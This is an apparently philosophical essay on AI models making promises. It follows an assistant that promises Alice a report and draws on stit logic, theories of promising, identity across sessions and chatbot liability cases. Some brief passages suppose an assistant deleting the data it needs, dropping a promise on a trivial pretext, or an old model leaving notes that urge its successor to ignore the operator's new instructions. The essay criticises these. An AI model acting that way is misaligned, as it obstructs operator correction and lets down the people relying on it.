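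*Deleted* shows that a promise can fail two days before it is due, because no strategy leads to a report once the only copy is gone. If Alice only checks on Friday whether an email has arrived, she can't distinguish *Deleted* from *Dropped*, even though the assistant went wrong at different times in the two cases and would need different corrections.

A good outcome can also be misleading. Suppose the assistant keeps the data on Wednesday but has no intention of sending anything on Friday. If the colleague sends the report first, Alice has it on time and has no reason to complain. In *Living up to one's commitments*, Thomas Müller (2008) argues that trust depends on whether agents live up to their commitments, not on whether the promised thing happens. He orders an agent's strategies by how stringent they are. In *A Question of Trust*, Müller (2006) says that an agent lives up to a commitment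 if its strategy is at least as stringent as the commitment requires, and that averaging over many commitments gives a measure of the agent's overall trustworthiness.

In Alice's week, "keep the data and send the report" is more stringent than "keep the data and send nothing", though the second still leaves the colleague able to help. Deleting the data is worse than either. Müller's measure would give the right result both for an assistant that got lucky and for one that sent the report through a mail server that lost it. But applying it requires information Alice doesn't have, since she sees only one history.

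### What stit theorists can answer

One objection is that requiring a guarantee is too strict, because real mail servers sometimes lose messages. If there is one history on which the assistant sends the report and Alice never receives it, then sending it does not see to it that she has it, and no strategy can guarantee that she will. A stit theorist can reply that the assistant should promise something within its power, such as sending the email and checking for an error message. This is sensible, but Alice wants the report, and she would probably accept a 99.9% chance of getting it. Computer scientists have developed probabilistic commitments for such cases.

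Another complaint is that the logic leaves out what agents know. Khaitovich calls the plain stit notion of ability "causal ability", which ignores whether the agent is aware of what its action would do. Suppose Alice has two addresses on file, and one no longer works. The assistant could see to it that she gets the report by sending it to the working address. But if it doesn't know which address works, it can knowingly see to this only by sending the report to both.

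Stit theorists have extended the logic to handle this, though they disagree about how. Jan Broersen thinks adding an ordinary knowledge operator is enough, so that an agent has the ability if it could act so that it knows it is seeing to the result. Horty and Eric Pacuit think there has to be a type of action, such as "send to both addresses", that the agent knows would guarantee the result. Some extension of this kind seems necessary for promises, because an assistant that could keep its promise only by guessing the right address should not tell Alice that she can count on it.

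Belnap also deliberately left intention out. Under his rule, an earlier choice must guarantee the result, but the agent need not have intended it. Suppose an assistant with no memory of its promise on Monday sends Alice the report on Friday as part of a routine mailing. It sees to it that she has the report, just as an assistant that remembered the promise would. Some philosophers will deny that the forgetful assistant kept a promise. But leaving intention out is useful here because we can work out which choices would give Alice her report without first deciding whether a language model has intentions.

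Forgetting is a more serious difficulty. Each choice in the tree belongs to the agent whether or not it remembers anything, and a strategy can depend on the whole past. But a Friday session with no record of Monday can't follow the rule "send the report if I promised it". In game theory, if a player can't tell two positions apart, any strategy open to the player must make the same choice in both. A Friday after a promise looks the same to a session without a record as a Friday after no promise, so the session could email Alice the report every Friday or never, but not only when it had promised to.

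Stit theorists could adopt the same restriction. The promise would then also apply to what the assistant does on Monday. If the assistant writes a note to read in Friday's session, it can tell the two Fridays apart, and a suitable strategy becomes available. Writing the note would be part of that strategy, just as keeping the data is.

The last difficulty is that the tree treats the assistant as one agent that chooses on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Belnap assumed that agents never split or merge, which is reasonable for people. Applying his logic to programs that run in separate sessions goes beyond what he and his co-authors argued for. There are at least two ways to do it.

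One can treat the assistant as a single agent that sleeps between sessions. Belnap allows for moments at which an agent has only one possible "choice", which contains every history, and says this certainly describes people when they are asleep. The strategy for Alice's week then needs no change. If nobody starts the assistant on Friday, it has no real choice that afternoon, so it does not refrain from sending the report. Whether the failure is the assistant's depends on what it could have done earlier, such as scheduling a run on Monday. If it had no way to arrange a run and nobody else was going to start it, none of its strategies could guarantee the report. This makes precise the idea of an empty commitment that Tang and colleagues describe.

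The alternative is to treat each session as an agent. Monday's session can then write a note and schedule a run, but it can't choose for the session that runs on Friday. If it says "I will send it", it is making a statement about what another agent will do, so it can give its word but cannot strictly promise. In Belnap and colleagues' theory of joint agency, several agents together guarantee what none of them can guarantee alone. Monday's session, Friday's session and the operator might form such a group.

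Copies that run at the same time are harder to treat as a single agent. Suppose two instances start on Friday afternoon, and one sends the report while the other decides against it. An agent makes one choice at each moment, so the two instances can be one agent only if their two decisions together count as a single choice, as a committee's votes do. That may be a fair description if a program coordinates the instances. If nothing coordinates them, it is more natural to count them as two agents, and the tree alone does not determine which one owes Alice the report.

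## When a promise binds, lapses or may be broken

The assistant's strategy for Alice's week covers how to keep the promise, but not whether the promise still holds when something unexpected happens. On Wednesday Alice might write that she no longer needs the report, or the meeting she wanted it for might be cancelled. When the data arrives, it might include prices that the company has agreed to keep secret from Alice's team. A human assistant would face the same cases, so we can ask what the promise requires without first deciding whether a machine can promise.

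### Four explanations of the duty

David Hume and John Rawls based the duty to keep promises on a useful social practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought that promises make no sense outside human conventions. People first keep their word because they see that they gain from a system of mutual trust, and moral feeling develops later. Rawls compared promising to baseball, where nobody can hit a home run without the rules. His rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X "unless certain excusing conditions obtain". Someone who takes the benefits of a just practice but ignores its rule is free-riding. So when circumstances change, it matters whether the practice excuses breaking a promise for that reason. Rawls did not list the excuses in detail, but a useful practice could excuse people after an earthquake, though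 hardly whenever a better offer came along.

T. M. Scanlon objected that this picks out the wrong victim, since a broken promise wrongs the promisee and not everyone who makes promises. Under his own principle, the assistant must send Alice the report if it deliberately leads her to expect it, knows that she wants to be sure of it, means to assure her, and both of them know all this. The exceptions are if she consents to its not sending the report or if it has some "special justification". A change in circumstances matters if it supplies such a justification, or if it falls outside what the assistant led her to expect.

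Owens holds that the promisee has the right to enforce or waive the promise, and that people want this authority for its own sake as well as for planning. Molina (2020), in *Promises, Rights, and Deontic Control*, similarly says the promisee gains a full range of control over the promisor's obligation. So when circumstances change, Alice decides whether to enforce or waive the promise. Breaking it can wrong her even if she loses nothing, which philosophers call a bare wronging.

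De Kenessey argues in *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation* that a promise is a proposal to decide something together. Unlike an offer, which needs an explicit yes, a promise stands unless somebody objects. The promisor should then treat the decision like a firm plan of their own and reopen it only if the situation changes unexpectedly. Even then, the promisor cannot drop it alone, because the decision belongs to both parties. De Kenessey takes it as given that joint decisions bind people, and uses this to explain the other features of promises.

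The four theories give these verdicts on whether the assistant still owes Alice the report:

| What happens before Friday | Practice (Hume, Rawls) | Expectation (Scanlon) | Authority (Owens) | Joint decision (de Kenessey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice writes that she no longer wants the report | No, the practice allows release | No, she has consented | No, the decision was hers | No, unless the assistant successfully objects |
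| Her meeting falls through and nobody can reach her | Yes, unless the practice excuses this | Depends on what it led her to expect | Yes, until she decides otherwise | Yes, until she agrees to drop it |
| She has stopped expecting the report, because the last five never came | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Sending the report would reveal secret prices | It has an excuse for not sending it | It has a special justification for not sending it | Yes, but it should not send it | Yes, but a weightier reason overrides this |

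The missing expectation is an awkward case for Scanlon because it seems to excuse the assistant for being unreliable. The other main theories have awkward cases too. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* collects several, including two strangers who exchange promises across a river although they share no practice of promising, and a promisee who dies and so can no longer hold authority. The paper proposes that a promise expresses a resolution, and that the duty to keep a promise comes from what resolutions require of people. Since no theory handles every case easily, an assistant's judgments are better supported where the theories agree.

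### Release by the promisee

Under all four theories, Alice can cancel the promise. If she writes "Don't worry about the report", the assistant no longer owes it to her. The position that gives someone this power over a particular promise is called standing. A colleague who says Alice probably won't need the report gives some evidence of that, but does not release the assistant from the promise unless Alice has authorised him to speak for her.

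The assistant cannot release itself from a promise. De Kenessey gives the example of promising his partner that he will wash the dishes. If she tells him not to bother, he is free without having to agree, but if he asks to leave them until tomorrow, he has to wait for her to say yes. He thinks this is a sensible precaution, because the person who has to keep a promise is likely to be too eager to drop it. So the assistant can't write on Thursday, "I'll skip the report unless I hear from you", and treat Alice's silence as permission, because that would make her do something to keep what she has already been promised.

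De Kenessey thinks a promisor may also challenge a release. He imagines a grandchild who has promised to help a frail, proud grandmother move house, and who insists on keeping the promise when she says she doesn't need help. If Alice says "don't trouble yourself" only out of politeness, the assistant could ask whether she would still find the report useful. If she says no, the assistant should accept the release. On Owens's theory, the assistant has no duty left to argue about once Alice releases it, though it could still send the report as a favour.

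### Unstated conditions

Few people spell out every condition when they promise. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered promises whose effects turn out very different from what the parties foresaw. He expected nearly everyone to agree that the promisee should then release the promisor, but found opinion divided about whether the promise still binds if the promisee refuses. Some would say it does, while others would say that every promise is made on the understanding that circumstances will not materially change. That condition is too vague to help the assistant much, since circumstances change every day and it is unclear which changes are material.

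Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that someone who makes a promise normally communicates, in words or through the context, a reason to do the thing for the promisee's sake. They call this reason the point of the promise. On their account, promising strengthens the reason and shields it from competing ones. The promisor must then either do the promised act in a way that serves the point, or do something else that clearly serves it at least as well.

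Several familiar judgements follow from this. A woman who promises to meet a friend for a drink at a pub at eight breaks her promise if she leaves at 8.01. A woman who promises to wear a red jacket so that a friend can spot her in a crowd may wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat instead, if she tells him in time. A man who promises his model ship to a fellow collector need not hand it over if she has given up collecting and wants it for kindling.

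Suppose Alice mentioned on Monday that she needs the report for a meeting about regional budgets. An email with a blank attachment would not keep the promise. A link to a spreadsheet with the same figures might, if the assistant warns her and she can open it. A good analysis of the company's competitors would not, because Alice could reasonably prefer the figures. If the data arrive with one region missing, the assistant should send the report and mark the gap, provided the other regions would still help her at the meeting.

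If the meeting falls through, the promise loses its point, and on Riedener and Schwind's account it no longer binds the assistant. Owens disagrees and thinks Alice may still hold the assistant to its word without any further reason. On Riedener and Schwind's account, though, a promisor who merely stops believing in the point may still be bound. Suppose Rose, a Christian, promises to help at a baptism for the good of the child's soul, and then loses her faith. She still owes her help if the child's father, knowing the arguments that convinced her, could reasonably go on believing that baptism matters. Likewise, if Alice could reasonably think the figures will help her, the assistant may not drop the report because it has concluded that they won't. When it can reach her, it should ask.

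A promise can also depend on whether something the promisee said is true. Sidgwick held that a promise does not bind if both sides understood it to be conditional on a statement that turns out to be false. De Kenessey explains why deceit has this effect even without an explicit condition. A buyer promises $1,000 for a painting that the seller has falsely presented as a Van Gogh. A seller deciding honestly with her would have objected to the promise, so the two never made a joint decision. If Alice got a promise from the assistant by lying that the finance director had approved her request, that promise does not bind the assistant.

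### When keeping the promise becomes impossible

If the mail server fails on Friday, the assistant cannot be at fault for not sending the report that day. But the promise may still require it to act later. Riedener and Schwind describe a woman who has promised to return a book by Saturday because its owner wants it back. On Friday, a thief takes the book from her room. If the thief gives it to the owner, she has nothing left to do, but if the thief returns it to her on Sunday, she must hand it over then. The assistant should therefore send the report on Saturday if Alice can still use it. If she needed it only for a Friday meeting, a late copy would be useless, and the assistant should send her an explanation instead.

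The assistant is not excused if its own choice made the promise impossible to keep, as when it deletes the only copy of the data.

### Conflict with a weightier duty

Suppose now that the data arrive and include the secret prices. The assistant should not send the report, but the promise has not lapsed, because sending it is still possible.

Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, argues against this. He imagines someone who has promised a scarce drug to one group of patients and then learns that it would save more lives elsewhere. Even if it is right to send the drug elsewhere, the promisor would feel that he had wronged the first group and would want their forgiveness. If a storm had destroyed the drug, he would feel only regret. Owens infers that a weightier duty can justify breaking a promise without ending the obligation to keep it. In his everyday example, someone promises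 to have lunch with one friend, then promises to help another move house, and cancels the lunch to do so. Helping with the move may be the right choice even though the lunch was promised first, but he still owes the first friend an explanation and perhaps a free lunch. Thomas Hobbes held that the earlier promise makes the later one void, and this example is good evidence that he was wrong.

Riedener and Schwind would describe the case of the secret prices differently. They would say that the duty of secrecy prevents the promise from obliging the assistant to send the prices, but that the point of the promise still applies to the next best thing, so Alice has a claim to a report without them. Owens would say that she had a claim to the full report and that the assistant was right not to meet it. In practice she should get the same email. The difference matters more if no useful version of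 the report is possible. Owens would still have the assistant ask for Alice's forgiveness, while Riedener and Schwind would let it reasonably just express regret.

On most theories, a promise rules out some competing reasons, so a promisor should not weigh the appeal of a later invitation against it. Owens gives the example of someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend. A serious injury just before departure can end the obligation to go, but a minor one can't. If the promisor goes elsewhere because of a minor injury combined with the appeal of a more attractive holiday, they wrong the friend. The assistant would do something similar if it used a trivial formatting problem in the data as a reason to turn to a more interesting request.

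An order from the operator can also be a reason against keeping a promise. If the operator forbids the assistant to email financial data, the assistant may have to obey, but the order doesn't release it from its promise to Alice. She may still have a complaint, and the assistant should tell her before Friday that it can't email the data, even if it doesn't share the order's wording.

### Promises to do wrong

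The case changes if everyone knew on Monday that the prices were secret and the assistant promised to send them anyway. Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that no promise can oblige anyone to do what is "in itself unlawful", because nobody has the power to do it. More recently, Seana Shiffrin has agreed that such a promise is invalid, though she thinks the promisor does wrong by pretending to take on an obligation. Judith Jarvis Thomson blames a promisee who accepts a promise knowing that it will wrong somebody.

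Owens now leans towards the view that even wicked promises bind. He considers a man who promises to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. The man should stay at home, but he wrongs his accomplices by letting them down unless they release him first. Owens thinks this makes sense only if the promise bound him. He also doubts that we can separate intrinsically wicked promises from ordinary ones that conflict with other obligations. It is not always wrong to accept a promise that one knows will wrong somebody, since it is usually up to the promisor to work out how to keep it.

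The getaway driver's relief is weak evidence, since he might only be relieved to have avoided a quarrel with dangerous people. Riedener and Schwind's middle position seems more persuasive. They imagine a woman who promises a friend that she will kill his rival for a job. She has no obligation to kill anyone, but because she promised in order to help him find work, he can ask her to proofread his application instead. If the purpose of a promise is wrong, the promise creates no obligation at all. So if Alice wanted the secret prices to plan a budget, the assistant should offer totals that do not reveal them. If she wanted to leak them to a competitor, it owes her no substitute. It should not send the prices on any of these views.

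### What the assistant owes after a justified breach

An assistant with a good reason for breaking a promise is not to blame for breaking it, but it usually still has duties to the person it made the promise to. The first is to tell Alice promptly. If the assistant finds the secret prices on Wednesday and tells her that day, she can look for other figures or move the meeting. Telling her on Friday evening would be just as honest but of little use to her. Telling her does not cancel the promise, and, as de Kenessey observes, compensating her for her losses doesn't either.

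The assistant should also do whatever part of the promise it still can. Riedener and Schwind take up the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails in a duty, the reasons for it still apply and give rise to a secondary duty. A father who has promised his children to give up smoking, and then smokes at a party, owes them an apology, but he must also not smoke again, because the point of the promise was his health. In Alice's case, the assistant might give her the report on Friday without the prices and ask the legal team for permission to show her the rest.

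Repair is needed when Alice has lost something by relying on the promise. American contract law has a similar rule, promissory estoppel, which can let a person recover losses from relying on a promise that a court would not otherwise enforce. If Alice turned down another analyst's help because of the assistant's promise, someone should help her find a replacement. An apology can be short, but it should state what the assistant promised, what it did instead and why, without revealing the secret it was protecting.

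### Promising against the evidence

A further question is whether the assistant should have made the promise at all. In the earlier example, even a promise conditional on the data has a one-in-eight chance of failing. The promise looks insincere if the assistant believes that it may well fail, but if the assistant believes that it will succeed, it seems to be ignoring the evidence.

People who promise to quit smoking or to stay faithful may have evidence that they will fail. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that such promises can still be both sincere and rational, because when it is up to us whether we do something, our reasons for doing it help determine what we may rationally believe we will do. In an interview with Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*, he imagines a runner who has an 80% chance of getting a place in a marathon through a lottery, and an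 80% chance of running it if she does. The lottery is outside her control, so she has to make her decision conditional on it. But she can't decide to run on condition that she runs, so she should treat the second figure as a measure of how hard the task is and train accordingly. Marušić also rejects the alternative of promising only to try. "I promise to try to be faithful to you" sounds hollow because it suggests that something other than the speaker's own choice might prevent it.

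D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, defend retreating to a promise to try. If your car often fails to start, you should promise to try to collect a friend from the station, because that tells the friend to have another plan. They think such a promise can also be right when the weakness is one's own, as when a child at confession promises to try never to lie again. On their view, it is irresponsible for a lover to promise to wait for someone going to war without some evidence of being more likely than others to succeed, such as an unusually good plan. A lover who has such evidence is no longer promising against the evidence. *The Promising Puzzle* similarly concludes that promising against the evidence is morally problematic, but that people's evidence often supports more confidence than the general failure rate suggests.

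In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor defends a stricter standard, that one should promise only what one knows one will do. His main evidence is that it sounds absurd to say "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will". Speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese find the equivalent sentences just as bad. He grants that a smoker may have good reasons to promise to quit without knowing that she will, but compares them to an offer of a million dollars to assert that it will rain, which may justify making the assertion without making it a proper one. On this standard, a traveller whose airline is often late should promise to take the flight due at five rather than to arrive by five. Beddor also considers a weaker rule, on which one must know only that one will keep the promise unless one has an excuse.

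Beddor's standard casts doubt on the message suggested earlier, which combined the odds with a promise to send the report if the data arrive. Once Alice does the arithmetic, the promise amounts to "If the data arrive, I promise to send it, but there is a one-in-eight chance that I won't". Marušić could defend the promise if avoiding the remaining failures were entirely up to the assistant, but some are not, because perhaps nothing will start it on Friday. And a runner who resolves in January can renew her resolve on the day of the race, while Friday's session will have no information about Monday's resolve unless it finds a record.

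The evidential reply therefore seems better suited to the assistant, at least for a report that Alice needs for her work. Marušić's advice to treat a poor record as a sign of difficulty is still useful. On Monday the assistant can schedule Friday's run, store a note and check that it has permission to use the data. If these steps make failure rare, it can promise the report on condition that the data arrive. If it would still fail to deliver one report in eight, it should tell Alice and promise only to try, so she can arrange another source for the figures.

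## Who is bound when an AI agent promises

An AI assistant told Alice, "I will send the report on Friday," but the session that wrote this ended on Monday. If the report does not arrive, Alice needs somebody to complain to. Whether anybody owes her the report depends on whether the assistant's words made a promise and, if so, whose promise it was.

### Whether a language model can promise

The best-known conditions for promising come from John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969). The speaker must describe a future act of their own. The hearer must want it done, the speaker must believe this, and it must not be obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker must intend to do it, and must intend the words to create an obligation to do it. The speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise from the words that they are meant to create this obligation.

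The assistant's message to Alice easily meets the conditions about wording and circumstances, but the conditions about intention are harder to meet. Searle relaxed one of these because people can make promises they don't mean to keep. The speaker need only take responsibility for intending to act. But he still required the speaker to intend to take on an obligation, and it is doubtful that a language model has that intention.

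Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, try to replace intentions with objectives, which a system can have without being conscious. On their account, a machine has an objective if it represents how the world should be changed, acts on that representation, and has enough concepts and ability to infer to make sense of it. Their example is RobotCop, an imaginary traffic robot that questions speeding drivers and then chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. It speaks as a proxy for the police, much as a tax collector writes demand letters on behalf of the state of Missouri. The collector need not mean the demand personally, as long as the letter stays within the state's commitments.

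Green and Michel argue only that such machines could assert, warn and give orders, and they doubt that their argument covers every speech act. A sincere apology, for instance, requires regret. Promises seem easier to include, because the obligation would fall on the organisation rather than the machine. On this view, if the operator has authorised the assistant to promise reports, the assistant's promise to Alice is a promise from the operator.

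In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But suppose a future Alexa that keeps learning from you promises to buy you a new product on its release day, and doesn't. Amazon did not choose those words and can't find out why the purchase never happened. It can only check that the program works, and a learning program is expected to make mistakes. A promise is owed to a particular person, but nobody seems to owe this one. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either extend responsibility to the chatbot or conclude that it never really spoke, and he prefers the first option.

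He concludes too quickly that Amazon owes nothing because it is not to blame. A courier firm that promises delivery by noon owes the delivery even if it can't explain why the driver got lost. The gap looks more real for a companion app that tells a lonely user it will always be there, since the company may never have offered that. It looks much less real for an office assistant that a company deployed to send reports.

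Other philosophers deny that there is any promise to attribute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models lack these intentions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues more narrowly that giving one's word requires a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation. He regards this disposition as a kind of respect, and holds that anyone who has it is owed respect in return. He thinks we don't owe language models that respect, so they must lack the disposition.

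Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* takes a middle position that fits Alice's case well. It argues that language models respond to norms, since they adjust and repair what they have said when challenged, but do not own norms, because they don't treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to. The assistant could apologise for a missing report and send it within a minute, and still be unable to take responsibility for the delay.

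Refusing to recognise machine promises would also cause problems for people. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, points out that someone who receives a promise by email can no longer be sure that a human wrote it. If only human-written promises count, nobody can safely rely on an emailed one. He suggests that an utterance is a promise because of what it adds to the "conversational score", the running record of what the parties have said and committed to, and not because of the speaker's intention. The recipient could then treat the message as a promise without investigating who or what composed it, but would still need to know whose commitment it was.

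### Five candidates for the promisor

The "I" in the assistant's message could refer to the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model), the instance that was running on Monday, or the conversation thread. It could also refer to the deployed agent, with its instructions, tools and stored memory, or to the operator, a person or organization.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user is talking to a thread, a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out why Chalmers rejects the other candidates. Weights are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them. A particular machine handles many people's conversations at once, and any conversation can move to another machine. One model running across several machines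 is also ruled out, because a service can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that Chalmers compares the thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world.

Congdon mostly agrees, but doubts that threads are as unified as this suggests. A service could in principle alternate between two models word by word and still produce coherent text. A single instruction to play a villain can also reverse everything the assistant seemed to believe. Alice's problem is simpler, because Friday's run isn't part of Monday's thread if it starts a new session.

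That makes the deployed agent attractive, because stored text can connect separate sessions. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A document called the Card lists eleven values and describes Ada's voice and style of reasoning, and software inserts it into every session together with relevant memories. Ada's identity is kept entirely outside the model's weights, so the design could work with a different model.

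An agent whose identity is defined by text can also lose part of that identity if some of the text is missing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs such a failure in Paul, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When the software resumed a conversation without the text that set up the persona, the model remembered having been Paul but stopped speaking as him. An assistant in this state could find Monday's promise in its records and read it as another agent's promise.

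### Five things that can happen before Friday

Each candidate leads to a different answer when something changes during the week. In the fourth case, one copy of the assistant promises Alice the only large meeting room free on Friday morning, and another copy promises the same room to her colleague Ben.

| What happens | Trained weights | Running instance | Conversation thread | Deployed agent with memory | Operator |
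|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session ends | Remain, with no trace of the promise | Gone | Dormant until somebody resumes it | Continues, and can act if it stored the promise | Still owes the report |
| Somebody wipes the memory | Unchanged | Has the promise only while it is still running | Survives if the transcript does | Continues, but has no way of knowing what it owes | Still owes the report |
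| The operator upgrades the model on Wednesday | Replaced | Gone | Can continue on the new model | Continues, perhaps with different judgement | Still owes the report |
| Two copies promise the same room | One promisor, two promises | Two promisors, one promise each | Two promisors, one promise each | One promisor if the copies share a memory, otherwise probably two | One promisor, two promises |
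| Another company's model takes over the task | No longer involved | Gone | Continues if the transcript moves too | Continues if its memory and instructions move too | Still owes the report |

The weights survive the end of the session, but they are a poor candidate because many people use them at once. If the weights had promised Alice her report, every other customer's assistant running on that model would owe it to her as well. The running instance is also a poor candidate, because it is usually gone within minutes and its promise would almost never outlast the conversation.

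The double booking shows why it matters how we count promisors. If each instance is a promisor, each made one sensible promise that it could have kept, yet Alice or Ben will be left without a room. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show the danger of miscounting. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never improve Betty's behaviour. If both are content so long as either succeeds, treating them as separate people lets them share out the blame to suit themselves. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law has to treat whatever shares a set of goals as one entity, which is hard to identify from outside. The operator is easier to identify. It promised one room twice, so it owes the room to both people and must make amends to whoever doesn't get it.

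Even finding the operator can be difficult. A corporation has to register a subsidiary, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent can create further agents with no record of the authority each one acts under. The person responsible may not know these agents exist, so Ben could hold a promise from an agent that nobody admits to running.

If an agent promises to send something on Friday but its memory is wiped before then, leaving no record of the promise, it does nothing wrong by sending nothing. But if the operator wiped the memory on Thursday without checking for open promises, the operator is at fault, much like the assistant that deleted the only copy of the data.

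Under long-settled contract law, someone who owes a service can usually have somebody else perform it, but remains liable unless the customer agrees to hold the substitute liable instead. The operator can therefore move the task to another company's model without asking Alice, but it needs her agreement to transfer responsibility for the promise to that company.

The operator is the best candidate for who owes Alice the report, because it is the only one that persists through all five cases and the only one that can pay compensation. The deployed agent is still the best candidate for what has to do the work, since Friday's run can act on the promise only through the agent's memory and tools. If Alice runs the assistant herself, she is both operator and promisee, and "I will send it on Friday" is closer to an alarm she has set than to a promise. But if her assistant promises Ben a report on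 her behalf, the promise is hers.

Arbel and colleagues propose another candidate, the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its acts would need a secure digital certificate. It would remain the same party after an upgrade or a change of supplier, just as an ordinary company does after replacing all its staff. They want it because human owners often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do, so holding only the owners liable would prevent too little harm. An A-corp could owe Alice her report and compensate her from its own funds, but for a promise this modest, an operator with a name and address would be enough.

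### A successor that disagrees

Suppose the model that takes over on Wednesday thinks its predecessor should never have promised the report. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, the middle-aged man asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel that he cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to someone else, the young man she married.

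In this story the promisee changes, whereas in Alice's case the promisor does. The new model is most like the older Russian, whom the document ties to a plan he no longer believes in. He can't revoke the document alone, but he does nothing wrong by asking his wife to consent. Similarly, the new model may tell Alice why it thinks the report is a mistake and ask whether she still wants it. Unlike the wife, Alice hasn't promised anyone that she would refuse, so she can release the model from its commitment if she likes, but if she doesn't, the report is still due.

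The new model might argue instead that the promise was never its own. That may be right, but the operator still owes Alice the report and has given the new model the job. People seem to feel little obligation to honour somebody else's promises, as the economist Christoph Vanberg found in an experiment where participants switched partners. Models trained on human writing may behave similarly, so an operator would do well to state in the new model's instructions that it has taken over the old one's promises.

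An assistant should not copy the Russian's method, though. He wanted to stop his later self from changing course. If the old model left notes urging its successor to ignore new instructions, it would be trying to stop the operator from changing course, and the operator may have upgraded the model because its judgement was poor. The old model only needs to leave a note of what Alice expects on Friday.

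### What courts and lawmakers have decided

In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the site, they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused a refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator at the Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that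 Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise. The airline had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The difference mattered little here, because the tribunal measured the loss against the bereavement fare. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as an incremental step from older law about pre-programmed tools. An American court had earlier held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer issued.

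German courts have since reached similar results, again in cases about false statements. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misleading claims its website's chatbot made to consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that a court in Hamburg held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that a German association received government funding.

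A Chinese court has ruled on a promise made by an AI application. According to the news site Sixth Tone, a user named Liang asked the application about a university in June 2025, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the application offered to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that an AI system is not a legal subject and can't act as anyone's agent or representative, and that its offer did not express the provider's intent. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that nobody had authorised the system to make binding promises, and that Liang had not shown any harm.

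None of these courts treated the chatbot as a party that could owe anything. They disagreed on whether the company was responsible, largely because the facts differed. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about matters like fares, whereas the Hangzhou developer had not deployed its application to pay out 100,000 yuan. If Alice is a paying customer and the operator offers the assistant as a way to get reports, her case looks more like Moffatt's. But the Hangzhou court's reasoning is broad, and a court that followed it strictly might require a promise from the company itself. Nobody would then be legally bound by the promise Alice received, which is the gap Löhr describes.

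Lawmakers have mostly attributed an AI system's acts to the people who use it. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which serves as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who used the system to take it. A Californian law in force since January 2026 prevents companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

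### Promising within the operator's authority

The assistant can use the data, the mail server and the room calendar only as far as the operator allows, so it can't give Alice a claim to anything it has no permission to provide. On Green and Michel's account, the assistant speaks for the operator only while it stays within the operator's own commitments.

The operator may still have to pay when the assistant exceeds its authority. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, this can happen when a company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on its agent. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer-service role can easily lead customers to rely on it in this way. Apparent authority protects the customer but doesn't give the assistant permission, just as an employee's half-price sale of the company car may bind the employer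 and still be grounds for firing the employee.

So before it promises anything, the assistant should check what its instructions allow. If it still can't tell whether it may make the promise, it can ask, or tell Alice that it will send the report if the data arrive and the finance team approves. When it delegates part of the work to other agents, it can't give them more authority than it has.

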